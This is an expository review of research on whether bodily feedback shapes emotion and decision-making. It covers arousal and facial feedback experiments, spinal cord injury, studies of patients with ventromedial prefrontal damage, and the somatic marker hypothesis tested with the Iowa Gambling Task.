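Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer suggested in 1962 that Marañón's patients lacked a reason to be emotional. In their theory, an emotion requires both bodily arousal and an interpretation of it, so the same racing heart could be felt as joy or anger. They told male students that the study tested a vitamin's effect on eyesight, and injected them with adrenaline or salt water. They told some of the students who got adrenaline what to expect, told others nothing, and told the rest to expect the wrong effects, such as numb feet. Each student then waited with an actor. In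 one version the actor threw paper planes and played with a hula hoop, and in the other he grew angry over an insulting questionnaire.

The table gives each group's average rating of its own happiness minus its rating of its own irritation.

| Injection | With the cheerful actor | With the angry actor |
|---|---|---|
| Adrenaline, correct warning | 0.98 | 1.91 |
| Adrenaline, no warning | 1.78 | 1.39 |
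| Adrenaline, wrong warning | 1.90 | Not tested |
| Salt water | 1.61 | 1.63 |

In Schachter and Singer's experiment, students who could attribute their racing hearts to the injection took on less of the actor's mood, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that unexplained adrenaline will have more effect than salt water, but the differences in the students' ratings of their own moods were too small to be reliable. Even the students with the angry actor said they were more happy than irritated. Schachter and Singer suspected that these students were afraid of losing course credit if they complained, and observers did see more angry behavior after unexplained adrenaline than after salt water.

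Two attempts to repeat the finding failed in 1979. Gary Marshall and Philip Zimbardo found that unexplained adrenaline made people no happier than a placebo when the actor was cheerful. Christina Maslach produced the arousal by hypnosis instead, and her participants felt bad whether the actor was cheerful or angry. Schachter and Singer objected that both experiments had changed the original procedure. Still, an unexplained racing heart seems to be unpleasant in itself, so people can't interpret it as just any emotion. Rolls draws a more limited conclusion from the original study, that adrenaline can change how strong an emotion is but not which emotion it is.

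### Smiling on purpose

Feedback from the face is easier to change. In 1988, Fritz Strack and colleagues asked people to rate cartoons while holding a pen in their mouths, supposedly to study how people with disabilities manage everyday tasks. Holding the pen with the teeth produces something like a smile, and holding it with the lips produces a pout. People who used their teeth found the cartoons funnier than those who used their lips, with average ratings of 5.14 and 4.32 on a scale from 0 to 9. They presumably didn't know they were smiling, so they could not have been trying to please the experimenter.

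The study became a textbook example, but nobody repeated it exactly until Wagenmakers, Beek and colleagues (2016) did so in *Registered Replication Report*, with 1,894 participants in 17 laboratories. The average difference was 0.03 points, compared with 0.82 in the original study, and no laboratory found an effect that large.

Among other changes from the original, the replication used a camera to check how people held the pen. Another group argued that being filmed makes people self-conscious and found the effect only when no camera was present. However, *Studies reporting bodily feedback effects on motivation have poor evidentiary value*, a critical review, notes that the difference between the filmed and unfilmed groups was only marginally significant.

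For *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis*, Coles, March and colleagues (2022) brought together supporters and critics of the hypothesis, including Strack, to design a test they could all accept. They recruited 3,878 people in 19 countries and did not film them. Participants smiled or kept a neutral face for five seconds, using one of three methods, and then rated their happiness from 1 to 7. The main analysis included only the 1,504 who followed the instructions and showed no sign of guessing the study's purpose.

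| Method | Extra happiness, compared with a neutral face | Extra happiness, compared with tasks such as tapping a leg |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a photograph of a smile | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Moving particular facial muscles | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Holding a pen in the teeth | 0.04 | −0.15 |

The first two methods made people happier even when they saw no pictures (last column). Overall, smiling increased happiness about as much as looking at mildly pleasant photographs did. It did not reduce anger or anxiety.

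It is unclear why the pen failed. People who copy a smile may notice it and infer that they are happy, whereas people holding the pen don't realize they are smiling. If so, a facial expression affects feeling partly by giving people evidence of how they feel. But holding the pen also uses the biting muscles, and participants said the resulting expression felt much less like a real smile.

More recent results are equally mixed. In *The Facial Feedback Effect*, Kravljaca and Stanley (2025) had 134 younger and older adults pose expressions, and found that scowling made them angrier but smiling did not make them happier. *Facial feedback on the perception and memory for emotional faces* reports an effect on how people judge others' faces, rather than on how they feel themselves. People holding a pen in their teeth rated happy faces more positively, but not neutral or angry ones.

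Facial paralysis is a more direct test of whether people need to move their faces to feel emotion. According to *Applying Evolutionary Thinking to the Study of Emotion*, people with Möbius syndrome, who are born unable to move their faces normally, have normal emotional experience. A patient whose face was paralyzed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, also reported normal feelings. So people can be happy without facial feedback, even though it can add to happiness.

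### Spinal cord injury

A spinal cord injury cuts off feedback from far more of the body than facial paralysis does, and higher injuries cut off more. If James was right, people whose spinal cord is injured at the neck should feel the least emotion.

Hohmann, a paraplegic psychologist, interviewed 25 men with injuries at five levels of the spine. He asked each one to compare an emotional experience from before the injury with a similar one after it. All five men with neck injuries said they felt less fear, and four said much less. One had dropped a lit cigarette in bed where he could barely reach it, and after putting it out he was surprised that he hadn't been afraid. Anger and sexual excitement also declined across the group, and tended to decline more in men with higher injuries. However, nearly all the men had become more sentimental, and cried or got a lump in the throat at films and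 farewells. James could explain why these feelings survived, since the eyes and throat lie above the injury, but not why they grew stronger.

Hohmann knew the men well, which helped the interviews but may also have biased the results. An earlier interviewer had found few changes. Some of the same patients gave Hohmann different answers, and explained that he was one of them. But before he began, Hohmann expected to find a loss of feeling, and the men were comparing their present feelings with memories up to 17 years old. Rolls adds that the men had aged, and that severe disability can affect emotion in other ways.

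Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues (1991), in *Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings*, tried to avoid these problems in a study of 37 patients. The interviewers had learned about both kinds of theory and been told that they were equally valid. Patients rated changes in the strength, speed, duration and frequency of five emotions. On 18 of the 20 scales, the average rating showed an increase. Ratings from the 14 patients with neck injuries followed much the same pattern.

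For fear and anger, the patients also filled in a checklist that distinguished bodily experiences, such as shaky hands, from mental ones, such as wanting comfort or feeling a loss of control. Among the 23 who could recall comparable frights, the mental score rose from 10.8 to 13.1 after the injury, while the bodily score stayed at 7.6. Patients with higher injuries tended to have lower bodily scores, but not reliably lower mental ones.

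This is evidence against James, though weaker than it looks. The mental items describe urges and appraisals, and James never denied that someone without bodily feelings could judge a situation to be out of control. He thought the heat of the emotion would disappear. The patients' own ratings are harder for him to explain, because they said their feelings of anger and grief had become more intense.

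Other studies have found emotional deficits after spinal cord injury. Lucci, Sablone and Nista (2016), in *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing*, discuss a study in which people with complete injuries had trouble judging their own emotional response to frightening and anger-provoking scenes, but recognized emotions in faces normally. *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution* cites reports of less anxiety and weaker emotions after complete injuries.

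None of these patients had lost all feedback from their bodies. The vagus nerve carries signals from the heart and gut to the brain without passing through the spinal cord, hormones travel in the blood, and the face is unaffected. So a patient who still feels terrified doesn't refute James, but the results make it unlikely that feeling weakens in proportion to the feedback a person loses.

### Counting heartbeats

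Another approach is to compare healthy people who differ in how well they sense their own bodies. For decades, the standard measure was a heartbeat-counting test, in which people sit still and count their heartbeats without taking their pulse. The score for each interval is

1 − (difference between counted and actual beats ÷ actual beats)

Suppose a woman's heart beats 70 times in a minute during a heartbeat-counting test. She feels and counts 49 of the beats, so she scores 0.70. A man with the same heart rate feels nothing, but he knows that hearts beat roughly once a second, so he counts to 60 and scores 0.86, which is supposed to mean that he is the better judge of his own body.

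Many people do seem to guess their heartbeat counts, since scores fell sharply when Olivier Desmedt and colleagues told participants in 2018 to count only beats they actually felt. Other researchers found that most errors are undercounts, so a high score may partly reflect a willingness to report faint or imagined beats. A correlation between these scores and emotional intensity is therefore weak evidence that sensing the heart intensifies emotion. Even with a valid test, a correlation would not show which causes the other, since anxious people may pay more attention to their hearts.

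### Pacing the hearts of mice

Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (*Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, 2023) avoided both problems by controlling the heart directly. They used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into the heart muscle of mice, then fitted each mouse with a vest containing a light. Flashes through the skin made the heart beat at 900 beats per minute for half a second out of every two seconds. Control mice wore the same vest but lacked the protein.

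The fast heartbeat alone did not seem to bother the mice. They spent as much time on the side of a box where the light paced their hearts as on the other side. But on a raised maze with two walled arms and two exposed ones, they spent less time in the exposed arms than the control mice did. Pacing at 660 beats per minute, which is within the normal range, made no difference.

In another test, thirsty mice pressed a lever for water. With no risk of a shock, paced mice pressed as often as control mice. When one press in ten brought a mild shock instead of water, the control mice kept pressing almost as before, while the paced mice slowed down, and three of the eight stopped before the end. The control mice became this cautious only when the risk of a shock rose to 30%.

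Hsueh and colleagues then found that the fast heartbeat increased activity in the posterior insula, among other regions. When they suppressed that area during pacing, all six mice finished the lever task despite the shocks, while one of six did in the comparison group. Suppressing part of the prefrontal cortex did not help. Suppressing the insula did not make unpaced mice bolder, so it seems to have blocked the effect of the heartbeat rather than reduced anxiety in general.

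This is some of the best evidence that signals from the body can alter emotional behavior, and it fits the idea that arousal and context work together. It doesn't establish that the mice felt anxious. A fast heartbeat also changes more than the heart's signals to the brain. *Noninvasive optogenetic induction of cardiac arrhythmias alters systemic hemodynamics in mice* describes a similar technique that altered blood flow in the cortex. Hsueh and colleagues doubt that a drop in blood pressure explains their result, because drugs that lower blood pressure tend to reduce anxiety or leave it unchanged.

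The body may also matter more for keeping an emotional response going than for starting it. In *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation*, brain rhythms driven by a mouse's breathing influenced how long it stayed frozen in fear, but not whether it froze.

### Can the brain stand in for the body?

Bodily feedback can change how people feel, usually by a modest amount. This is a weaker claim than James's, which was that an emotion is the feeling of bodily changes. James later gave up the view that feedback produces fear of a bear, according to *Applying Evolutionary Thinking to the Study of Emotion*.

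Rolls concedes even less to the theory. He thinks its worst flaw is its starting point, because it doesn't explain why people run from a bear but not from a rabbit. Whatever process tells the two apart has already evaluated the bear, and Rolls sees no reason for the brain to signal that evaluation to the heart and then infer it from noisy feedback. He adds that people can have strong emotions about imagined events with only weak bodily responses, and that drugs that block the bodily changes do not block the emotion.

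These arguments count against the idea that emotion always has to pass through the body, but they are less convincing against the idea that the body plays a smaller role. The mice's brains responded to a signal from the heart, and the body can supply information the brain doesn't already have, such as how tired or ill the body is.

Defenders of bodily theories can also reply that the brain regions that normally register the body's state might simulate that state without any change in the body. The neurologist Antonio Damasio developed this idea as part of his theory of decision-making. A man with a broken neck could then feel afraid because his brain represents a pounding heart, even though he can't sense his own. This would answer Cannon's complaint that the organs respond too slowly to produce emotions, and it would explain why spinal injuries don't abolish emotion.

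The reply also changes the theory, because if a simulation is enough, feeling depends on how the brain represents the body rather than on the body itself. No injury below the neck could refute that version, so it has to be tested by studying the brain. Rolls points out that damage to the somatosensory cortex, which registers touch and body position, should then weaken emotion. He thinks this unlikely, but he cites a study in which patients with more damage there reported greater emotional impairment. The damage often extended into the insula and nearby areas, where it may have cut connections to the orbitofrontal cortex, which Rolls considers the real source of the emotion. Studying patients whose damage spared those connections would help decide between the two explanations.

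## People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex can take away much of a person's emotional life while leaving intelligence, memory and language intact. If people need emotions to choose well, these patients should make bad choices, and many of them do. But the same area also helps the brain value options, so the loss of emotion may not be the cause of their bad choices.

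### Phineas Gage and patient EVR

In 1848, an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman in Vermont. Afterwards he could still walk, speak and remember normally. But according to his doctor, John Harlow, Gage, who had been responsible and popular, stopped caring about other people's feelings and his own commitments.

The record of Gage's case is thin. Harlow published his main account of the change in 1868, eight years after Gage's death, and described Gage's character only briefly. Gage never took psychological tests, and nobody examined his brain after he died, so later researchers had to estimate the damage from his skull. He later worked for several years as a stagecoach driver in Chile, which suggests that he became fairly reliable again. Yet *The neurobiology of moral sense* treats the case as "unequivocally" demonstrating that moral judgment depends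 on particular brain systems, although there is no record of how Gage judged moral questions.

Much more is known about a patient, EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. He was a prudent, married father of two when, at 35, surgery to remove a brain tumor left him with damage to the vmPFC on both sides. As Schneider and Koenigs (2017) recount in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, he then lost his job because he was disorganized, went bankrupt in an ill-advised business, divorced, began a short relationship with a disreputable partner, and ended up living with his parents. Yet he did as well as other people, or better, on nearly every standard test of intelligence, language and attention. In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio reported that he could still reason about social and moral problems when someone presented them to him.

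EVR's case is better evidence than Gage's because doctors tested EVR and knew where his brain was damaged. But it is still a single, striking case, and a patient who went back to work after the same operation would probably not have become the subject of an article.

### Damage in early childhood

EVR, who was 35 when he had his operation, still knew the rules for how to treat other people but didn't follow them. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Like EVR, they had normal intelligence and behaved badly towards other people. Unlike him, they also reasoned poorly about moral problems, as if they had never fully learned the rules.

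Schneider and Koenigs describe a patient called J.P., whose frontal lobes were abnormal from birth. J.P. had average intelligence but lied constantly, stole cars, got into fights and was finally expelled from school. In a later study, people with early damage approved of violent acts that served only their own interests, while patients injured as adults did not.

These cases suggest that the vmPFC helps children acquire moral values, and that adults can still state those values after it is damaged. The evidence is limited because there are very few such patients, and because children who behave badly from infancy are punished more and have fewer friends, which could itself affect their moral learning.

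### Moral dilemmas

For *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) gave 50 imaginary scenarios to six patients with vmPFC damage on both sides, 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. All six patients had weak skin conductance responses to disturbing pictures and, according to interviews and reports from their families, felt much less empathy, guilt and embarrassment than normal.

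The patients answered like everyone else when the harm was indirect, as in turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. They were more willing than others to harm someone directly, but only in 13 hard cases, such as pushing a person off a bridge to stop the boxcar or smothering a baby to save a group of people. In these cases, the patients' odds of accepting the harm were 4.7 times those of healthy people. If a healthy person would accept it 30% of the time, a patient would about 67% of the time. In eight easier cases, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, every patient rejected the harm.

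Healthy volunteers rated the acts in the easy and hard cases as equally emotional, so weak emotion alone doesn't make people accept harm. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they knew. A rule against harming people settles the case of the abandoned baby. In the hard cases, that rule conflicts with a rule to save as many lives as possible, and the patients lacked the horror that leads many people to refuse.

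Other patients provide some support for this explanation. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that people with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory, were less willing than healthy people to accept such harms and had stronger skin conductance responses. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* (Tavakolan Haghighi, Bertasini and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 90% of patients with a dementia that changes people's personalities said they would push the person off the bridge, compared with 45% of healthy people and of patients with Alzheimer's disease. Other patients with the condition could still tell right from wrong on a questionnaire. However, the dementia affects much more of the brain than the vmPFC.

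### Unfair offers

In *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, Koenigs and Tranel (2007) had participants play the Ultimatum Game as responders to 22 proposers, who each offered a share of $10. Patients with vmPFC damage rejected offers of $3, $2 and $1 more often than people in the comparison groups did. Rejecting an unfair offer out of anger costs the responder money, so if vmPFC damage simply dulled emotion, the patients should have accepted these offers.

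*The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that a general change in emotional responsiveness can't explain both this result and the responses to the moral dilemmas. Koenigs and colleagues answer that the damage weakens concern for others and makes frustration harder to control. The dilemmas were imaginary and about other people's interests, while the unfair offers involved the patients' own money. This fits reports from families, who often describe patients as both unfeeling and short-tempered.

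Anger may not be the whole explanation. Schneider and Koenigs cite a study in which patients' extra rejections declined when the money was more immediate and noticeable. Greater anger alone would not obviously explain that decline. Perhaps a promise of $2 later was worth less to the patients than to other people, so they gave up less by refusing it.

Other games show a clearer loss of concern. *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt* fitted a model to the choices of six patients. Like the model of *Golden Balls*, it includes separate penalties for ending up ahead of another person and for ending up behind. The patients behaved as if ending up ahead bothered them unusually little.

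### Choosing in circles

A person who cares about different things from other people can still choose consistently. Economists test consistency by looking for preference cycles. Suppose a man chooses an apple over a pear, a pear over a plum, and a plum over an apple. If he has a plum and will pay 10 cents for each swap he prefers, a trader can sell him the pear, then the apple, then the plum again. He ends up with the fruit he started with and 30 cents less.

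In 2007, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reported that ten patients with vmPFC damage made more of these cycles than other people when choosing between foods, colors or famous people. In *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, Camille and colleagues (2011) used a test from experimental economics and found a similar problem. These results seemed to show that people need the vmPFC to choose according to value at all.

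But a person with consistent preferences can also produce a cycle by changing his mind. If the man usually ranks apple above pear above plum but picks the higher-ranked fruit in each pair only 60% of the time, his three choices will form a cycle 24% of the time. At 95%, this falls to about 5%. So counting cycles can't distinguish contradictory preferences from changeable ones.

Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) separated the two possibilities in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* by repeating the same choices 15 times. Their 13 patients chose between artworks, between chocolate bars and between gambles. In choices made only once, the patients produced 9.9% of the possible cycles, compared with 5.7% for 20 healthy people. But in the repeated choices, no patient significantly violated a model in which each choice follows a consistent ranking,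 though the ranking may change from one choice to the next. Four of the healthy people violated it when choosing between gambles.

So the patients still had preferences, but weaker ones. This may not be specific to the vmPFC, since ten people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes made cycles almost as often (9.1%). The damage also doesn't make every kind of choice worse. In *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021), 18 people with medial prefrontal damage bet on which of two options would win. Healthy people's bets depended partly on the size of their previous bet, which had no bearing on their chances, and the damage reduced some biases of this kind.

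### Working for someone else

Most of these studies had ten patients or fewer. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) tested 25, along with 15 people with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. Each participant waved to a stranger, seeing only the stranger's gloved hand, and then made 150 choices between resting and squeezing a handle. Resting always earned one credit. Squeezing at 30% to 70% of their full strength earned between two and ten credits, which went to the participant in half of the choices and to the stranger in the rest. Credits were worth up to £5 to each person, although the stranger was one of the researchers.

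The formula that best described people's choices reduces the reward by the square of the effort:

value of working = reward − K × effort²

K is how much a person minds the effort, and each participant had one K for working for themselves and another for working for the stranger. Another number represents how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose squeezing at 60% of full strength, the fourth of the five levels of work, counts as an effort of 5 and earns 6 credits. With a K of 0.1, working is worth 6 − 0.1 × 5² = 3.5 credits, more than the 1 credit for resting. With a K of 0.22, working is worth only 0.5 credits, so resting is better.

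When the stranger would benefit, K was 2.2 times as high in the vmPFC patients as in people with brain damage elsewhere. When participants themselves would benefit, K did not differ between these two groups. The vmPFC patients earned 27% less for the stranger than healthy people did, but about as much for themselves.

Part of the shortfall arose after the patients had agreed to help. They squeezed hard enough 95% of the time for themselves but 87% for the stranger, while healthy people succeeded about 97% of the time for both. Since the patients could do the task, Lockwood and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of motivation.

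The location of the damage also mattered. Patients with damage near the midline were less willing to work for the stranger and more willing to work for themselves. Among the vmPFC patients, those with damage further to the side showed the reverse pattern. This could help explain why earlier studies disagreed, since a group's average would depend on how many patients had each kind of damage. Lockwood and colleagues don't claim a sharp boundary between the two areas.

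### Learning and empathy

In the squeezing task, participants could see what each choice would earn. In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025) tested whether patients could learn this without being shown. On each trial, participants picked one of two symbols, one with a 75% chance of earning points and the other with a 25% chance. The points earned money for the participant, for a stranger or for nobody.

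When the stranger would benefit, the 28 patients with vmPFC damage chose the better symbol 57% of the time, which was not reliably above chance. They did better when the points were worthless, so they had not simply lost the ability to learn. The 124 healthy people learned equally well in these two conditions. Damage to the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, near the midline, was associated with learning less from the stranger's wins. The results fit those of the squeezing task well, but the evidence is not fully independent because the researchers recruited patients for both studies from the same database.

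Patients might do little for others because they avoid thinking about other people's feelings. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*. Before seeing each of 40 photographs of child refugees, participants chose whether to focus on the child's feelings or to describe the child's appearance. The 13 patients chose feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 37% for healthy people. The groups did not differ on a second task either.

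The study was so small that it could detect only a fairly large difference. Choosing to think about a child's feelings also required little of the patients and helped nobody. In another experiment that Scheffer and colleagues describe, participants overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy and then divided money with that person. Most people gave more to a person they believed was suffering, but patients with vmPFC damage did not. These patients may be willing to consider another person's feelings without being moved to help.

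### Small groups and untidy injuries

Most of these results come from single cases or small groups of patients whose injuries differed. A slow-growing tumor gives the brain time to adapt, while a burst blood vessel damages it suddenly and often on one side. Head injuries usually harm other areas too. The effects may also depend on which side is damaged, and some studies suggest that this dependence differs between men and women.

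An injury to the vmPFC can also cut nearby bundles of nerve fibers that connect other regions, so a patient's problems may come from areas that look intact on a scan. Comparing patients with people who have damage elsewhere controls for the general effects of brain injury, but not for the loss of these connections.

The patients' emotional problems also differed between studies. Clinicians and relatives reported that all six patients in the study of moral dilemmas had lost much of their guilt and empathy. The patients in Gueguen and colleagues' study described themselves as no less empathic than healthy people did. Their problems may have been milder, or they may not have noticed them, since poor insight is a common effect of the damage.

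### Lost values or lost control?

Researchers have attributed these patients' behavior to a loss of emotion, valuation, social knowledge or inhibition. Lost knowledge is the least convincing explanation for people injured as adults, because they can usually state the rules they break. The patients are bad at recognizing emotions in faces, but Schneider and Koenigs report that they improve when someone tells them to look at the eyes.

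A loss of inhibition could explain why patients rejected the offers and why patients in one experiment told a stranger about things like cheating on a spouse. It doesn't explain why patients squeeze a handle less hard for someone else, since there is no impulse to restrain in that task.

The evidence that these patients lose emotion is mixed. Vietnam veterans with vmPFC damage had less depression than other veterans, and reported less sadness and guilt but normal levels of tiredness and poor sleep. In another study, however, patients responded normally when researchers tried to change their moods, and had more negative feelings overall than other people. In his theory of somatic markers, Damasio claims more narrowly that patients lack the emotional signals that normally warn people about the results of a choice.

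A problem with valuation explains the unstable preferences. It also fits the findings of *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making*, in which patients took a version of the test for habits in animals. After eating one food until they were full of it, they kept choosing actions that earned more of it. Yet they rated its pleasantness normally, so they knew they no longer liked it much but didn't act on that knowledge. EVR was similar if he still cared about his marriage and his work. In both cases, the damage seems to have weakened the connection between what people value and what they do.

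This explanation works less well for the squeezing task. The patients worked well for rewards they would keep themselves, so they had not lost the general ability to act on their values. They seem to have cared less about the stranger. On Scheffler's account, a patient who no longer feels anything for other people has stopped valuing them, even if he still believes that they matter. But whether patients will work to earn a stranger a few pounds is a poor test of their deepest commitments. It would be better to follow patients who are parents and record what they give up for their children over several years.

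## The somatic marker hypothesis and the Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio proposed the somatic marker hypothesis to explain why patients such as EVR make bad decisions even though they can still reason well. He attributed their bad choices to their loss of emotion. James had claimed that bodily changes produce the feeling of an emotion, and Damasio added that these changes also help people choose. Much of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from a single card game, the Iowa Gambling Task, and researchers have disagreed for more than twenty years about what it measures.

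### From a bad experience to a gut feeling

Suppose a woman opens a café with a charming friend, who disappears and leaves her with his debts. Years later, a charming colleague invites her to start a business. The account that Damasio (1996) gives in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* would explain her reaction in four steps:

1. While the café is failing, her stomach is in knots for weeks. Her vmPFC records a link between this kind of situation and this bodily state.
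2. When she considers the colleague's offer, the vmPFC uses the link to bring the state back. Her stomach may actually tighten, and her brain then registers the change. Damasio calls this the body loop. In the "as if" loop, the vmPFC signals directly to the brain regions that register the body's state, and they respond as if her stomach had tightened.
3. The bodily state occurs together with her thoughts about the new business and marks it as a bad prospect. If she notices the state, it works as an alarm. If she doesn't, it can still bias her against the offer.
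4. She rejects the offer quickly, and has fewer options left to compare by reasoning.

Damasio thinks that the body loop evolved first but that people may now use the "as if" loop more often. Without markers, he argues, a person's options would all seem about equally good. She would have to compare them by logic alone, which is slow and may leave out what she has learned from experience.

In an early test, Damasio's group showed people pictures of landscapes and of disturbing scenes such as mutilated bodies. Healthy people had skin conductance responses to the disturbing pictures, while patients with vmPFC damage did not. The patients still responded to loud noises. Damasio expected this because he thinks simple threats act on the body without involving the vmPFC.

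Another result from the same experiment fits the hypothesis less well. Linquist and Bartol, in *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*, point out that the patients responded as strongly as anyone when they had to describe the pictures aloud. They could evidently still produce the bodily response, but just looking at the pictures did not trigger it. Linquist and Bartol suggest that such patients may fail to notice that a situation calls for a decision, rather than fail to evaluate their options.

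### Strong and weak versions

Linquist and Bartol count at least 38 versions of the hypothesis. Damasio and his colleagues have sometimes written that people need somatic markers to make decisions and sometimes that markers only help. They have also differed on whether markers make decisions faster, better or both, and on whether they help people think of options, evaluate them or act on them.

A strong version of the somatic marker hypothesis holds that people can't choose well under uncertainty unless signals from the body warn them before they consciously know what is wrong. A weak version holds only that emotional signals help people choose, and these signals need not be conscious or come from the body. One good experiment could refute the strong version. The philosopher Giovanna Colombetti considers a similarly general version hard to disprove in the laboratory because Damasio's group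 defines somatic markers so broadly.

### Four decks of cards

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and others at the University of Iowa introduced the Iowa Gambling Task in 1994 to mimic decisions in which nobody can calculate the outcome. A player receives a $2,000 loan of play money and picks cards one at a time from four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. The experimenter says that some decks are worse than others, but doesn't say which ones or that the game will end after 100 cards.

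| Deck | Paid per card | Paid over ten cards | Penalties in ten cards | Total penalties | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $1,000 | Five, of $150 to $350 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,000 | One, of $1,250 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | $500 | Five, of $25 to $75 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $500 | One, of $250 | $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay more than decks C and D but lose money overall. They are equally bad, but deck A spreads its losses over five cards while deck B has them all on one card. Decks C and D are equally good and differ in the same way.

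The bad decks look better at first. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* (Chiu and Lin, 2007) lists the decks card by card, and the first penalty in deck B is on the ninth card. Someone who picks only from deck B is therefore $800 ahead after eight cards and $350 behind after nine. With deck D, she would be only $400 ahead after eight cards, but still $250 ahead after ten. Even deck A doesn't put her behind until the tenth card. A successful player usually has to start by liking the bad decks and then change her mind.

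### What the Iowa group found

In the 1994 study, 44 healthy people tried all the decks and gradually came to prefer C and D. Six patients with vmPFC damage kept choosing mostly from A and B, lost their whole loan, and had to borrow more. EVR took the test several times and never improved.

The patients might have been too attracted to the large payments or too indifferent to the penalties. To check, the researchers reversed the game, so that the good decks had large immediate penalties and even larger occasional rewards. The patients still did badly. The researchers concluded that the patients respond to whatever is immediate and neglect later consequences, whether good or bad. They called this "myopia for the future".

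In 1996, Bechara and colleagues measured skin conductance during the Iowa Gambling Task. After some experience with the decks, healthy players began to sweat more in the few seconds before picking from a bad deck than before picking from a good one. Seven patients with frontal damage that included the vmPFC showed no such anticipatory response, though they did sweat after losing money. The researchers interpreted the healthy players' anticipatory sweating as a sign of somatic markers that steered them away from the bad decks.

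The most famous result came from a 1997 experiment in which researchers interrupted ten healthy people and six patients every ten cards to ask what they thought was going on. On average, healthy players had a hunch about the decks by about the 50th card and a clear idea by about the 80th. But before they reported any hunch, they had already begun to prefer the good decks and to sweat before risky choices. About 30% of the healthy players never got a clear idea but still chose well. Half of the patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

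The 1997 study seemed to support even the strong version of the hypothesis. Healthy players had bodily warnings and chose well before they knew which decks were bad. Some patients, who had no such warnings, chose badly even when they knew.

### Did the players already know?

The interviewers in 1997 asked broad questions, such as what players knew about the game. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) asked 20 healthy people more precise questions after every 20 cards. Players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, and knew roughly what those decks paid. They reported the best strategy more reliably than they followed it. Another 20 people, who answered only the original questions, played equally well, so the detailed questions probably did not teach players how to win.

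In a separate study, Caroline Bowman and colleagues found that players could rate the decks better than chance after only 20 cards. If players know this early which decks are bad, that knowledge could both guide their choices and make them sweat.

In 2005, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied to Maia and McClelland in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*. They argued that the hypothesis is about emotional signals and doesn't depend on whether players also have conscious knowledge. They added that Maia and McClelland had not measured skin conductance, and that in their own study anticipatory sweating began when players had at most a hunch.

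Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) wrote the most thorough assessment of the early evidence, a critical review titled *The somatic marker hypothesis*. They see this reply as a retreat from the 1999 claim by members of the Iowa group that "non-conscious biases guide reasoning and decision-making behaviour before conscious knowledge does". They also doubt the claim about timing, because Maia and McClelland found that participants had some knowledge within the first 20 cards, and because the two laboratories measured knowledge so differently that their estimates of when it appeared are hard to compare.

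The patients who knew which decks were bad give Bechara and colleagues a better argument. If knowledge causes the sweating, these patients should have sweated before choosing a bad card, and they didn't. But the damage may have prevented their knowledge from affecting their skin. Damasio himself describes the vmPFC and nearby areas as the only known part of the frontal lobes that sends signals to the centers controlling such bodily responses. If the damage blocked those signals, the missing sweat would be a side effect of the injury and would not explain the bad choices.

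The patients show that knowing the best option isn't always enough to make someone choose it. Maia and McClelland's healthy players showed this too, to a lesser extent, though some may have picked from bad decks to learn more about them. But neither finding establishes that a bodily signal normally connects knowledge to action.

### Changing one's mind about a deck

Patients with vmPFC damage often have trouble with reversal learning, which requires them to stop doing something that used to earn a reward. If they do badly at the card game because they can't give up their early preference for the bad decks, they should play normally when no such preference forms. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this in 2005 by rearranging the opening cards so that the bad decks no longer looked better at the start. Patients with vmPFC damage then did as well as healthy people.

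The patients' success in the rearranged game is a serious problem for the idea that they can't look ahead. They still had to prefer small payments with small penalties to large payments with larger penalties.

Bechara and colleagues answer that reversal learning itself needs a "stop" signal, and that this signal is a somatic marker. They also report that some patients who pass simpler reversal tests still fail the card game. Like healthy people, their patients left a bad deck after a loss, but they went back to it sooner and more often. In a mathematical model of patients' choices, the latest outcome likewise had much more influence than earlier ones.

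Some evidence supports treating the two abilities as separate. In another study, people with schizophrenia who had marked loss of motivation and expression learned the original game normally, but chose at random when the researchers later changed which decks were good. So reversal learning may not explain everyone's score. But if every "stop" signal counts as a somatic marker, the hypothesis includes the reversal-learning explanation and no longer competes with it.

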